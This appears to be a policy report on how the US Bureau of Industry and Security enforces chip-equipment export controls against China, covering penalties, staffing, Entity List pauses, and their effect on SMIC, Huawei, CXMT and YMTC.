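Two weeks after the settlement, Peters told a House subcommittee that the financial penalties for breaking export control law were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He compared the limit of about $374,000 per violation, or twice the transaction's value, with the roughly $1.2 million per transaction that the government can impose under its separate arms export rules.

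That comparison is more relevant to parts than to machines. For any sale above $600,000, twice the value already exceeds $1.2 million, so a higher fixed limit would not have increased Applied's fine. It could have made a large difference for Exyte, whose violations averaged about $219,000 each. With a limit of $1.2 million per violation, BIS could have fined Exyte at least $15.6 million.

A bill from Keith Self, a Republican congressman from Texas, would raise the fixed limit to $1.2 million and the other limit from twice to four times the transaction's value, according to his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). Under those limits, Applied's maximum fine would have been $505 million. In the simple model, the break-even chance would fall from 25 to 12.5 percent, the same effect as doubling the chance of being caught under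 the current law.

Other lawmakers want to give the government more than the current five years to bring a case. *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie, 2026) proposes ten years for both civil and criminal cases, arguing that investigators increasingly face shell companies and long-running schemes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the two bills 44 to 0 on April 22, 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025) and *H.R. 8202* (2026). In August, Husted and Warner introduced the longer deadline in the Senate in *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (2026). Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

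The Applied case shows why the five-year limit on bringing charges can be too short, even without shell companies. The first attempted shipment was already more than five years old when BIS settled. Applied waived its right to object to the delay, and may have agreed earlier to suspend the time limit, as companies under investigation often do. Without such an agreement, 33 of the 54 completed shipments would have been too old to charge by November 2026. A company that expects a slow investigation therefore has a reason not to cooperate.

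A ten-year deadline could also slow investigations by reducing the pressure to finish them. With a 50 percent margin and the same discount rate, a company that expected to pay the maximum fine nine years after a sale would profit on average unless its chance of being caught was above 59 percent. A late penalty is still better than none, but BIS would deter more violations by imposing the same penalty sooner.

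## Does BIS have the capacity to enforce the rules?

BIS has too few investigators for the cases it already knows about, and its inspections in China are poorly suited to chip fabs. Neither problem explains why it stopped adding companies to the Entity List in October 2025, about three months before Congress raised its budget.

### How a violation becomes a case

Suppose an American company sells a $3 million etcher to a Shanghai distributor, knowing it will pass the machine to SMIC. The company needed a license but never applied for one.

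BIS will not find the sale in its license applications, because no one applied for a license. It can also search the electronic declarations that exporters file with the US government, which list the goods, their value, their classification and the recipient. An analyst might notice that this distributor has never bought chipmaking equipment before. But the declaration lists the distributor as the recipient, not SMIC, and the seller chose the classification.

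These declarations also cover only goods leaving the United States. Applied Materials sent its half-built implanters to its own subsidiary in South Korea, so its American declarations presumably showed routine shipments to an allied country. The onward shipment from South Korea to SMIC did not require an American declaration.

Other leads may come from a competitor that lost the order, an employee of the seller, or an intelligence agency. The seller may also report its own violation in the hope of a smaller fine, as Exyte did.

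Someone at BIS then has to decide whether to assign an agent to the lead. Agents can subpoena the seller's emails and interview its staff in the United States, but they have no such power over the distributor in Shanghai. They also need a technical expert to confirm how the rules classify the etcher and whether it required a license. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". He asked for 38 more positions in the licensing half of BIS, largely so that engineers could make these technical assessments.

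If the evidence holds up, BIS can charge the seller and seek a fine, or the Justice Department can prosecute if it can prove the seller broke the law willfully. Many cases end in something milder, such as a warning letter. In fiscal 2025, BIS sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative cases, and its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It also detained 705 shipments and seized 232.

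Chipmaking equipment accounts for little of this work. None of the first eleven defendants on the agency's list of fiscal 2025 convictions had sold it. They include people who smuggled guns to Mexico, sent aircraft parts to Venezuela and falsified export papers for stolen cars. Agents also spend time on AI-chip smuggling, including one case that involved $2.5 billion of servers.

### End-use checks in China

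The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can check a buyer before approving a license or inspect the goods after they arrive. It completed over 1,400 of these end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024 and reported 1,840 in 73 countries for fiscal 2025. Only 54 of the 2025 checks took place before shipment. BIS processes about 30,500 license applications a year, so it visits the buyer in advance for fewer than one in 500.

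Export control officers, whom BIS posts to American embassies and consulates, did about 88 percent of the fiscal 2025 checks. Agents visiting from the United States and other embassy staff can do the rest. According to Axios (2025), Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that BIS had 12 export control officers. If these 12 did all of the officers' checks, each averaged about 135 a year, or more than two a week, often across several countries. That pace suggests the visits were fairly short.

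Under a 2004 arrangement between the US and China, BIS officers can check a factory in China only if China's commerce ministry agrees to that check. Ministry officials arrange the visit and go along. The ministry can therefore block a check by refusing it or by never setting a date.

In October 2022, BIS responded to long delays by setting deadlines. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS asks for it, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose reliability it could not confirm. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List.

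The Unverified List is a fairly mild sanction. Exporters cannot use license exceptions for a company on it. If a shipment needs no license, they must first get a signed statement in which the company promises to obey the rules and cooperate with checks. Most sales can still go ahead, so the pressure on the company and its government comes mainly from the threat of adding the company to the Entity List.

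That threat seems to have worked at first. China's commerce ministry began scheduling checks again, and in December 2022 BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List. But that same month BIS moved YMTC, which it had put on the Unverified List in October, to the Entity List. BIS's published reason was the risk of diversion to Hikvision, not a blocked inspection.

BIS can also punish a company that allows a check but misleads the inspectors. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes a rule that added six companies in China and elsewhere to the Entity List. One of BIS's grounds was "dilatory or evasive conduct" during end-use checks, including giving false information.

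The threat is weaker during a trade truce, when Chinese officials can see that BIS is not adding Chinese companies to the Entity List. Chinese companies may also have become more reluctant to cooperate with their suppliers' own inquiries. An expert whom Kharon quoted in May 2026 expected some companies to keep helping American and European suppliers, but thought this would get harder now that China's law against complying with foreign sanctions had become more prominent.

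BIS's annual report does not give the number of end-use checks in China. Congress should know more, because a law passed in August 2025 requires BIS to report to several committees each year on end-use checks and on license applications involving the Entity List and the MEU List (Akin, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, 2025).

### Why a fab is hard to inspect

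An end-use check works well for goods that should be in a known place. If an exporter shipped 40 crates of electronics to a warehouse in Shenzhen, an officer can count the crates and compare serial numbers. Missing crates are good evidence of diversion.

A BIS officer visiting a fab can check an etcher's serial number, but that only confirms the machine is there. By changing the settings, the fab can use the same etcher for 28 nm chips in the morning and 7 nm chips in the afternoon. To find out which chips it makes, the officer would need the settings, production records and probably some of the wafers, as well as enough engineering knowledge to understand them. Fabs treat that information as a trade secret. They also know when the officer is coming and can change what the machine is doing that day.

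More officers would allow more visits, but the extra visits would not solve this problem unless BIS also had more engineers and better access to production data. They would be more useful for finding machines that a fab had moved to another site.

An end-use check would probably not have exposed Applied's violations either, because an officer visiting SMIC would have found the implanters in the fabs that had ordered them. Applied broke the rules by exporting the machines without a license, which BIS could establish only from documents about how and where the company had built them.

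Toolmakers' engineers work inside the fabs and can see much more than a visiting officer. But toolmakers may lose customers they report, and employees may lose their jobs for reporting their employer.

### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

Julie Johnson, a Democratic congresswoman from Texas, questioned Kessler at a July 2026 hearing about the second problem, which her office's *Johnson in Committee* (2026) describes as BIS's lack of whistleblower protections for people who report export violations.

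Some senators have proposed paying informants as well. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information produces. Its sponsors were mainly concerned with smuggled AI chips, but at those rates someone who reported Applied's Korean shipments would have received between $25 million and $76 million. Dozens of people at Applied must have known about the shipments, and a reward that large could easily make up for the loss of a career.

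Rewards for informants suit the toolmaking industry because a few large companies make most of the sales, keep detailed records and can afford large fines. Rewards would do less against a small trading company that vanishes before BIS can collect anything. An agency with more leads than it can handle would gain most from informants who bring documents, which can save an agent months of work. But rewards would also attract weak or mistaken tips, and having to read more of these could make the backlog worse.

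### Staff and money

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024 and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Adjusted for inflation, funding rose 52 percent.

More than half of BIS's 182 new positions went to a new office that deals with foreign threats to American information technology, such as Chinese software in cars. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. The part of BIS that writes rules and reviews licenses grew from 217 to 218, even though the number of license applications it processed rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023. Additions to the Entity List rose by 151 percent over the same decade, from 185 a year to 465. End-use checks rose by 46 percent, about as much as the enforcement staff.

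GAO found that 52 of BIS's 585 funded positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. More recent staff losses are harder to measure. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a letter posted in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). That figure covers the whole department, and she asked in the same letter how many people had left BIS itself since January 2025. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) refers to significant turnover at BIS but gives no number.

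Funding for enforcement is now rising quickly, although Congress has provided less than the $303 million the administration requested for BIS in fiscal 2026. A Senate committee first proposed $211 million, $20 million more than the year before, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final figure was $235 million, according to a Senate Appropriations Committee summary. President Trump signed the funding into law on January 23, 2026 (House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026)).

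The table shows what BIS had and what it wants next.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total funding | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement funding | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 (fiscal 2024) | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 | 65 |

The last row may exaggerate the recent growth. Kessler spoke of export control officers in 2025 but of "enforcement officials stationed overseas" in 2026, which could be a broader group.

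Congress seems willing to provide most of the $450 million requested for fiscal 2027. The House bill includes the full amount, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, and the committee approved the bill 32 to 28 in May (Bloomberg Tax, *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill*, 2026). The Senate version would provide $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). The fiscal year began on October 1, but the Senate committee was still working from a draft dated November 12 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

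Even the Senate's figure would be 76 percent more than BIS received for fiscal 2026. The agency would have trouble spending the added money quickly, because new agents need security clearances and training before they can run a case involving chip technology. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS began hiring agents and overseas officers after the fiscal 2026 increase, so many of them will still be learning the work when the next group arrives.

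It is also hard to say whether 669 is the right number. Kessler said the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the budget request would only slightly more than double it. GAO found that BIS had last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016 and had apparently stopped using it after fiscal 2017. BIS told GAO that it had used a staffing model for a new assessment of its needs in March 2024, but did not provide the model. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendation to plan further ahead, then told GAO in December 2025 that it did not intend to respond further. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

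Kessler's account of overworked investigators is believable, and the length of the Applied case supports it. But without estimates of how long investigations take and how many promising leads BIS drops, Congress cannot tell whether the extra 370 positions would clear the backlog or make only a modest difference.

### Why BIS officials give different penalty totals

BIS officials have given two different figures for 2025 penalties. Kessler put the total at $324 million. Peters, who runs enforcement, gave $192 million, plus more than $81 million in forfeitures (property or money that courts took from offenders) and $5 million in restitution. The agency's annual report contains the components of both figures.

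| | Fiscal 2025 | Calendar 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalties | $108 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines | $84 million | |
| Forfeitures | $82 million | |
| Restitution | $5 million | |
| All criminal sanctions | $171 million | $216 million |
| Total | $279 million | $324 million |

Peters reached $192 million by adding only administrative penalties and criminal fines. Including forfeitures and restitution, as Kessler did, brings the fiscal 2025 total to $279 million. Kessler's total is another $45 million higher because it covers the calendar year, when courts imposed more criminal sanctions than in fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 through September 2025. The administrative total is about the same for both periods.

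Kessler cited the increase from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million as evidence of much tougher enforcement. Most of the rise in administrative penalties came from one settlement, in which Cadence paid $95 million of the $108 million total. The other 52 administrative cases in fiscal 2025 brought in about $13 million, an average of roughly $250,000 each. BIS had collected $10 million from administrative cases in calendar 2024.

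The same is true of 2026. Kessler told Congress in July that administrative penalties had already doubled from the previous year, but Applied's fine alone was more than twice the 2025 total. A June penalty against the German company Bosch added $36 million, over sensors and software that reached Huawei.

A large fine shows that BIS is willing to take on a large company, but it is a poor guide to how many violations the agency can investigate, especially when the conduct took place years earlier. Indictments from BIS investigations rose 45 percent, from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. That increase is probably closer to the real growth in activity, although agents had begun many of those cases earlier too.

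Peters also argued that BIS brings in far more money than it costs. That argument helps justify a larger budget, but it could encourage the agency to favor cases against rich defendants. A small distributor that supplies SMIC with a critical part may do more harm than its fine suggests.

### Slow licenses and scattered records

License applications took an average of 62 days in 2025. In her letter, Warren contrasts this with 38 days in 2023 and blames current management. But the average was already 60 days in 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, so nearly all of the slowdown came before the second Trump administration. A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 also held up reviews.

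The average may still leave out a serious problem, because it covers only the applications that BIS has finished. Warren cites press reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, despite a legal requirement to resolve them or send them to the president within 90 days. She also cites press reports that Kessler was slowing decisions by reviewing large numbers of documents himself. BIS processed about 20 percent fewer applications in 2025 than it averaged annually from 2019 to 2023.

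American toolmakers cannot ship to restricted fabs while they wait for a license, so delay does not weaken these controls the way a shortage of investigators does, though the fabs may buy from foreign competitors instead. BIS has also become much less willing to approve such sales. It reported granting only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, all for unusual situations such as closing operations in a country under sanctions. The Biden administration had granted more than 2,100, most of them for SMIC and Huawei. Slow licensing does more harm to exporters with ordinary customers, and those exporters have less reason to cooperate with an agency that does not answer them.

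Old and poorly connected computer systems also make decisions worse. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, but the Defense, Energy and State departments review them in a classified one. BIS stores its background reports on foreign buyers on a third, classified website, which only some reviewers can use. Energy Department officials told GAO that they might not know a report existed. Some reviewers recommended denying an application just to start the formal dispute process, in which BIS would have to share what it knew.

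Defense officials also said BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licenses without consulting them. BIS acknowledged doing so for five and explained that the conditions were redundant or did not apply to the sale. Removing a condition can make later checks harder, because it may have given agents something specific to verify, such as where a fab must keep a machine. BIS asked for $3.5 million in fiscal 2025 to start modernizing its systems, much less than the cost of the new agents.

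Congress is considering changes to licensing. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a proposal that includes new technical advisory committees. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44 to 0 to approve another bill on the review of disputes between departments.

*Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) finds that BIS is also engaging less with industry. BIS staff handled 35,516 calls and emails in fiscal 2025, about 4,750 more than the year before, but some of the calls may have come from companies that could not find guidance elsewhere.

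### The pause in new Entity List additions

BIS added 463 parties to the Entity List in 2022 and 465 in 2023. It added about 140 in 2025, the last of them on October 9. In her letter, Warren reports no further additions as of late July 2026, although one of her questions mistakenly refers to four. Miller & Chevalier also found none in the first half of 2026.

This was a sharp slowdown. Koren and Spicher (2026) calculate in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* that BIS added to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, it would have made about seven rounds of additions between October 9 and June 26.

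A long pause makes the list less useful because companies change their names and set up new intermediaries. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. BIS had to update the entry in 2022 and 2024 as the company renamed itself. A Chinese fab is harder to hide than a trading company, but the distributors that buy parts for it can change just as easily.

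A staff shortage is a weak explanation for the pause in listings. BIS listed companies in March, September and October 2025 on a smaller budget, and wrote the Affiliates Rule in the same period. It stopped adding companies around the time of the trade truce with China, and did not resume after Congress gave it another $44 million. Koren and Spicher report that Commerce paused export control actions affecting China after the October 2025 summit between President Trump and President Xi.

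The strongest evidence of a political decision concerns companies that were nearly added to the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The account relies on unnamed sources. If it is right, officials had already researched the companies and voted, and only publication remained, so extra analysts or agents would have made no difference to CXMT's suppliers.

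Lawmakers from both parties raised the pause with Kessler on July 14. Legis1 (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to using export controls as leverage in trade talks, while Bill Huizenga, a Republican, pressed Kessler about guidance that appeared to let Chinese companies keep smuggled AI chips. Kessler in effect told those who wanted more rules and listings that more regulation does not mean more security. *BIS's New Enforcement KPI* (2026), from the export controls podcast Red Flags Rising, highlighted that he prioritized enforcement over new rules and listings.

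Kessler has a point. Each new listing creates work for suppliers and investigators, and a long list that nobody enforces may mainly burden the companies that obey it. BIS had listed SMIC years before the Applied settlement, but 54 implanters still reached its fabs.

The 370 new enforcement positions would accomplish less if the Entity List stayed frozen. Koren and Spicher counted seven enforcement actions in the first half of 2026, and six came from violations of Entity List restrictions. An agent cannot build that kind of case over a sale to a company that BIS has not listed. Larger penalties also give toolmakers more reason to avoid listed fabs, which makes it more important to list the right ones.

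Congress may try to speed up the process. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill from Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, that would require faster consideration of proposed changes to the Entity List (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026)). That would help if departments were taking too long to vote, but it would not have helped with companies the panel had already approved unless the law also made BIS publish the result. The incentive to wait also remains, since the United States and China extended parts of their truce in November.

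## Have the controls slowed the fabs they target?

The controls have held back China's most advanced chips, but they have not stopped its chipmakers from expanding. Whether that counts as success depends on the goal, and supporters have different ones: denying China advanced chips, slowing the growth of its chipmaking capacity, and keeping equipment away from companies that supply the armed forces. BIS designed the rules mainly for the first goal and deliberately left most production of older chips alone.

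### SMIC is still making 7 nm chips

SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips made without an EUV scanner in 2022, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Four years later, N+3, its best process in mass production, is still in the 7 nm class. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3. SMIC had packed the transistors more densely than before, but the chip was still much less efficient than foreign rivals.

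The research group Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half the density of the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest AI chips. Epoch expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm this decade because SMIC cannot buy EUV scanners. SMIC is developing a 5 nm process with DUV immersion machines, but the American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that this process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 percent of the chips work.

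Yields at 7 nm are better but still poor. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites an estimate that SMIC's 7 nm process has a defect density of about 0.14, roughly double that of two TSMC processes. If the unit is defects per square centimeter, as is usual, a simple model gives the share of working dies as e^(−DA), where D is the defect density and A is the die area.

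| Logic die | At SMIC's defect density (0.14) | At half that density (0.07) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C, about 665 mm² | 39% | 63% |
| Huawei Ascend 950, about 400 mm² | 57% | 76% |

Real yields are probably lower, since the model ignores dies that work but run too slowly. The model still shows why Huawei, whose Ascend line is China's leading family of AI chips, chose much smaller dies for its 2026 chip. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with about three at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

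SMIC's advanced capacity is growing despite these problems. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. These projections, which come from an analyst firm, imply that capacity would grow by about a third each year.

### How many AI chips Huawei can make

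Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000 Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 and rejected the low figure because SMIC could make more than a million dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. Epoch AI estimates 800,000.

Much of that output relied on foreign parts. Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. China also acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mostly from Samsung. The 2025 total is therefore a poor measure of what Chinese fabs could make by themselves.

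The forecasts for 2026 are harder to compare because some count dies and others count finished chips.

| Source | Figure for 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* | 600,000 Ascend 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies in all | People familiar with Huawei's plans, September 2025 |
| Patel and colleagues | About 300,000 chips without more foreign HBM | Expected HBM output at CXMT |
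| American Enterprise Institute | Enough scanners to print at least 1.6 million dies | Number and speed of China's immersion scanners |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | Supply of each type of memory |

The Ascend 910C and 950 each contain two logic dies, so 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 of these chips. Bloomberg reported the target, but its own analysts describe the report as unconfirmed, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

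Epoch AI's estimate is the most detailed. It starts from memory because an AI chip is of little use without it.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and YMTC's subsidiary Wuhan Xinxin |
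| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Patel and colleagues had predicted a year earlier that CXMT would make enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to the 240,000 with Chinese HBM. They concluded that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 if smuggling stopped. Instead, output seems to have nearly doubled, mainly because Huawei designed a chip around slower memory that CXMT could already make in quantity. That chip moves data at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the version with HBM, so Huawei intends it for the part of AI work that depends least on memory speed.

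Epoch AI notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's expectations. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, since half of the total also comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship.

Even with 1.5 million chips, Huawei would be far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI equates them to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that went on sale in 2022, and estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100 equivalents. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the high end of the estimates. With only Chinese HBM, it could stay around 1 percent through 2028.

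By this measure, the controls have worked fairly well. Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026. But this success is mostly a result of the restrictions on HBM and the block on EUV scanners. It is much less clear how much the controls on ordinary chipmaking tools contributed.

### Memory or fabs: which is the bottleneck?

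If memory limits Huawei's chip production, SMIC should have spare capacity. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm², and a 57 percent yield leaves about 80 working dies, enough for 40 finished chips. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need about 2,200 wafers a month, less than 4 percent of the capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026. Even if SMIC also made every die for the 910Cs, the total would stay below 8 percent.

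Yet Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe 15 chipmakers competing for SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity, which they consider a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. The shortage may exist because SMIC uses most of its advanced lines for phone processors, which are smaller and easier to make, or because its real capacity or yield is well below the estimates. The public data cannot rule out the second explanation, which would mean that the tool controls are hurting SMIC more than the capacity forecasts suggest.

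A shortage of scanners is a less likely cause. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024 and that each could perform up to 2.4 million wafer exposures a year. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, some of which SMIC has to repeat. At 100 exposures per wafer, 90 machines could process about 2.2 million wafers a year, three times the 2026 forecast for SMIC. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the machines never stop and that none went to memory makers or older fabs.

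### CXMT and YMTC

CXMT has kept growing and moved to newer products. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues found it shipping DDR5, the current standard memory for computers, only a couple of years behind the South Korean and American leaders. They put its capacity at just over 250,000 wafers a month. They expected 300,000 by the end of the year, but elsewhere in the article they forecast 257,000 for 2026, just under 15 percent of world DRAM production. Neither forecast is evidence that US rules had stopped the expansion.

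The controls have been more effective against CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which they have probably delayed by a few years. Epoch AI judges that Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best and that CXMT was making very little of it at the start of 2026. Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei this year, but only 11 times as much in 2028 if Chinese production grows as planned. Patel and colleagues say CXMT can still buy equipment from Japan for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in HBM.

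YMTC's record is less clear. Gregory Allen's CSIS paper *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that US controls had "meaningfully reversed progress" in Chinese NAND manufacturing, though how long the setback would last was unclear. YMTC has since reportedly licensed patents to Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the companies it was trying to catch. The patents cover wafer bonding, a way of making memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and then joining them. *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) reports that Beijing may now require a license to export this technology. Foreign demand for the patents is good evidence that YMTC's engineering survived the 2022 listing, but it does not show how many chips YMTC can make without American suppliers.

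### Growth in older chips

Production of older chips has boomed. China made 484 billion chips in 2025, almost 4.5 times as many as in 2015 (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). That total counts a cheap power-control chip the same as an AI processor, so it shows the size of the industry but not how advanced its chips are.

SMIC's results support the same conclusion. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 36 percent higher than a year earlier and that it used 93.7 percent of its capacity. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that revenue rose again in the third quarter, to a record $3.19 billion, and that profit more than doubled from the year before. Ma writes for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper,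 and presents the results as proof that China's switch to domestic chips is irreversible. But some of the revenue growth came from higher prices, and the controls may have added to it by pushing Chinese customers toward a Chinese foundry.

In *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, Hsiao (2026) concludes that Chinese foundries can now fill their older production lines and make money on them, but still trail in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the most advanced chips.

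The growth of China's 28 nm production is a failure if the goal was to slow the country's chip industry as a whole. BIS did not have that goal, so the growth is not a failure by the agency's own standard. It would become one if fabs moved many of their 28 nm tools to advanced lines.

### The three-year stockpile

Chinese fabs bought much of their equipment before they needed it, which makes the effect of recent controls hard to see. In September 2026, *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (自由時報, 2026), an article in Taiwan's *Liberty Times*, reported that CXMT and YMTC had bought enough DUV scanners for three years of expansion, crediting the *Financial Times*. The original is probably an article by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu that Stanciuc summarized the same day in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026).

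The stockpile would let the two companies add production lines for three years without buying another scanner, but they would still need spare parts, servicing and many other kinds of machine from abroad.

Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports a broader estimate of 343 immersion scanners in China, including 270 ASML machines that can help make 7 nm chips. The estimate appears to come from a September study by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, which HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) also describes. That study estimates that up to 90 DUV scanners reached China in a year, about the same as the American Enterprise Institute's figure for 2024.

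Equipment executives had noticed the stockpiling by mid-2024. CSIS reports that the heads of ASML and the Dutch toolmaker ASM told investors that July that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" the tools they had bought. A Lam executive described similar behavior a month later. Patel and colleagues believe CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected BIS to put it on the Entity List, which BIS never did.

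The purchases have since dropped. China accounted for about 14 percent of ASML's sales in the second quarter of 2026, down from 33 percent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Tighter rules may finally be working, or the fabs may have enough scanners for now. If they do have enough, orders should recover as they use up their stockpile.

BIS contributed to the stockpiling by making its plans easy to predict. In the clearest example, BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on December 2, 2024, but did not require full compliance until December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China seven million HBM stacks in between. The shipments were legal and contained enough memory for about 860,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025.

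### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

Chinese toolmakers supplied only 3.2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2023, according to CSIS. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) breaks down the Chinese share for 2025 by type of tool.

| Type of tool | Chinese share of the world market in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% |
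| Deposition | 9.8% |
| Lithography | 0.2% |

Chinese suppliers' global market share rose in a year by 2.4 percentage points for deposition equipment and by 2.8 points for ion implanters, where it had fallen over the previous five years. Their share is higher within China, at about 23 percent of sales.

The lithography figure may soon be out of date. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught US China squeeze*, carried by Euronext. ASML's shares fell about 10 percent in two days.

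Another Chinese company, Yuliangsheng, has an immersion machine that SMIC and Huawei are testing. It suits 28 nm chips, but TrendForce reports that SMIC is using repeated exposures to make 7 nm-class chips with it. Stanciuc, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that the machine's lenses come from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If China cannot obtain more of those lenses, it will have difficulty turning a working prototype into a product.

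UBS analysts expect Chinese companies to make immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years, but not to produce a usable EUV machine within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. If they are right, the controls on immersion scanners will lose much of their value around 2030, while the EUV block will last considerably longer.

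### Do the controls speed up China's replacement of American tools?

Two CSIS papers disagree about this. One of them, Allen's *The True Impact*, argues that China had decided to replace foreign equipment long before the United States restricted it. An official Chinese roadmap from 2015 called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Research spending at China's largest listed toolmakers was growing rapidly before the controls and grew somewhat more slowly after 2021. American toolmakers' sales to China grew faster than their sales elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. China has also come to dominate solar equipment, which the United States did not control.

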